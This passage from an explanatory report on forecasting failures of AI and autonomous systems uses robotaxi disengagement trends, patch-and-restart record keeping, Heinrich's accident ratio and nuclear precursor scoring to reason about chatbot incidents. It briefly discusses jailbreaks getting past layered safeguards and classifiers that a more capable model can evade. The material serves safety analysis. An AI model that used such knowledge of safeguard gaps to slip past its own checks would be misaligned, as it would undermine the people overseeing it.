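where x_i(t) is the car's mileage that day, in thousands, and λ_0(t) is the number of events per thousand miles. If developers are making the software more reliable, λ_0 should fall.

Hong and colleagues tried three standard growth curves. One of them, the Musa–Okumoto model, sets λ_0(t) = b/(1 + abt), so the rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would if the early fixes removed the most common faults. For Zoox the best estimate of a was zero, which means a constant rate with no improvement. They also fitted a flexible curve with no fixed shape, which did clearly better than all three growth curves for Waymo and Pony AI on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. Those two companies' records therefore don't follow a simple pattern of steady improvement.

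Pan and colleagues used a simpler model in which each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month. The slope β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. The standard errors in the table allow for the extra variation in monthly counts. The last two columns convert the slopes to yearly changes.

| Company | β | Standard error | Change in rate over a year | 95% interval for that change |
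|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 0.016 | −22% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 0.012 | −58% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 0.042 | −83% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 0.023 | +10% | −36% to +89% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved, while the data for Waymo and Zoox are consistent with either improvement or decline. Waymo had the lowest rate of disengagements of the four, so its unclear trend doesn't mean that its cars were unreliable.

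Pony AI's improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. Hong and colleagues found that all of the company's events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. The steep fall may be partly due to a change in which cars were on the road.

Hong and colleagues found little sign that some cars were more prone to disengage than others from the same company (all the p-values were close to 1). But as noted earlier, the monthly counts for Waymo and Pony AI varied more than they would if disengagements were independent. Something that affected many cars in the same month, such as a software release or a new route, could explain both results.

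Trends like these greatly affect the forecast of a rare failure. Suppose a service currently averages one serious failure every 50 months. If that rate never changes, a failure will eventually happen, with a median wait of 35 months. If the rate falls as Cruise's did, the expected number of failures over all future time is 0.02/0.072, or 0.28, and the chance of ever seeing one is only 24%. With Waymo's slope, the chance is 61%, but Waymo's data are also consistent with a slope of zero, which would make it 100%. A developer should be very reluctant to assume that past improvement will continue indefinitely, because the most reassuring forecasts depend almost entirely on that assumption.

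These disengagement records are now historical. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Such cars have no driver to take over, so their makers need to record a different kind of failure. Disengagements were always an indirect measure, because they depended on the driver's judgement and missed any dangerous moment in which the driver did nothing.

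### When a new version restarts the clock

Pan and colleagues treat every change to a model, its tools or its policies as a repair, and want developers to compare failure rates before and after it. This requires knowing which version failed, which a product name may not show. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna while the July versions stayed in use in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. A report that "GPT-5.6 Sol" had failed that month could refer to the July or the August version.

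The August models used the safeguards that OpenAI had already described for GPT-5.6. But an unchanged classifier can become less effective when the model becomes more capable, because the new model might understand a language or code that the classifier doesn't. AISI gives this as a reason why a more capable system may be easier to attack. For a small update, it may still be reasonable to keep the classifiers' old records and start new ones only for the model's trained refusals.

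Restarting the record after a patch deletes past failures, so a developer who patches and restarts after every failure can always report a record with none. The 20 hospitals had three incidents in 755 copy-days. Suppose the developer patches the assistant, restores it at all 20 hospitals, and sees no incident in the next ten days. Keeping the old record gives three failures in 955 copy-days, for an estimated mean lifetime of 318 days. Restarting gives no failures in 200 copy-days, so the developer can't estimate the mean lifetime and can only give a 95% lower bound of 67 days.

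The developer can better judge the patch by calculating how long the patched copies must run without an incident to show that it worked. If the patch changed nothing, each failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined running time. Once the patched version has run for 755 copy-days, as long as the original did, the chance that all three failures came before the patch is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. To bring this down to 5%, the patched copies would need about 1,300 copy-days without an incident, which is 65 days for 20 hospitals. Until then, the developer has little reason to use a lower failure rate than before, unless it has direct evidence about the fix, such as a replay of the queries that caused the three incidents.

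Some changes are large enough to justify starting a new record. If the assistant gains permission to send prescriptions directly to a pharmacy, wrong doses that a nurse used to correct may now reach the patient. The old record still shows how often the assistant recommends a wrong dose, but no longer how often that leads to harm.

### Whether minor incidents predict serious ones

Developers have many more minor incidents than serious ones, so it would help if minor incidents predicted serious ones. Safety engineers have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He reported that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many companies concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce fatal ones in proportion.

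Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele objected that nobody could check Heinrich's original records, and that the most serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, a narrower claim than companies often drew from it.

An invented example shows why the kind of incident matters. A chatbot has 1,000 incidents a year. In 990 of them it makes an error such as giving an outdated opening time, and one in 10,000 of these leads to serious harm. In the other ten it reveals a customer's private data, and one in ten of these leads to serious harm. If the developers eliminate 90% of the first kind, total incidents fall by 89%, but the expected number of serious ones falls by only 8%.

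Public AI records can't establish the ratio. Zheng and colleagues describe an early analysis of the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly news reports. Of 72 incidents related to reliability, 29 (40%) involved deaths or injuries, whereas Heinrich's ratio would give about 9% for injuries of any severity. Journalists have little reason to report harmless errors, so the incidents that would form the base of Heinrich's triangle are missing. The vehicle records have the opposite problem, with many disengagements and few collisions. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling the two without a model of severity.

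The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more selective. For each power plant incident it examines, it calculates the probability that the incident would have gone on to damage the reactor core, and it counts the incident as a precursor only if that probability is at least one in a million. To calculate this, analysts take a model of the plant's safety systems, mark as failed whatever failed in the incident, and work out the chance that the remaining systems would have failed too. The method resembles the theorem for coherent systems, but it gives a probability for each incident instead of a time.

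The best-known precursor happened before the programme existed. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. In March 1979 the same sequence of errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The Davis-Besse incident did almost no damage, so it would have ranked low on a scale based on harm.

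For the chatbot with three safeguards, a developer could score each incident by the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose 100 harmful requests get past the input filter in a month. The model refuses 90, and the output filter stops the other ten. If the output filter misses 2% of the requests that reach it, each of those ten scores 0.02. The 90 refused requests score 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002 each, because the model fails to refuse one in ten. A rude answer to a harmless question scores zero, however many users complain.

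The scores are useful for deciding which incidents to investigate first, but adding them up would overstate the risk. The total is 0.38 serious failures a month, but the expected number is 0.2 (100 × 0.1 × 0.02). The extra 0.18 comes from counting the 90 refused requests as if they might still get through, although the refusal's miss rate already accounts for the ten that did. The 2% also has to be measured on requests that got past the other two safeguards, because the output filter may do much worse on those than on an ordinary test set.

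Companies are starting to grade jailbreaks in a similar way. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared benchmark based on a jailbreak's outcome and impact. Consistent grades would help forecasters distinguish a jailbreak that produces one rude sentence from one that unlocks a category of dangerous help. Forecasters would still need to record how many safeguards each jailbreak got past, because an attack that the last safeguard happened to stop has no impact.

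Acting on precursors also makes them less useful for prediction. If developers quickly repair every weakness that lets a request past two of three safeguards, most of the remaining serious failures will defeat all three on the first attempt. The developers' log may then show no connection between minor and serious incidents, even though the repairs prevented many serious ones. To measure how well precursors predict serious failures, an analyst would need to know which incidents led to a repair and how soon each repair took effect.
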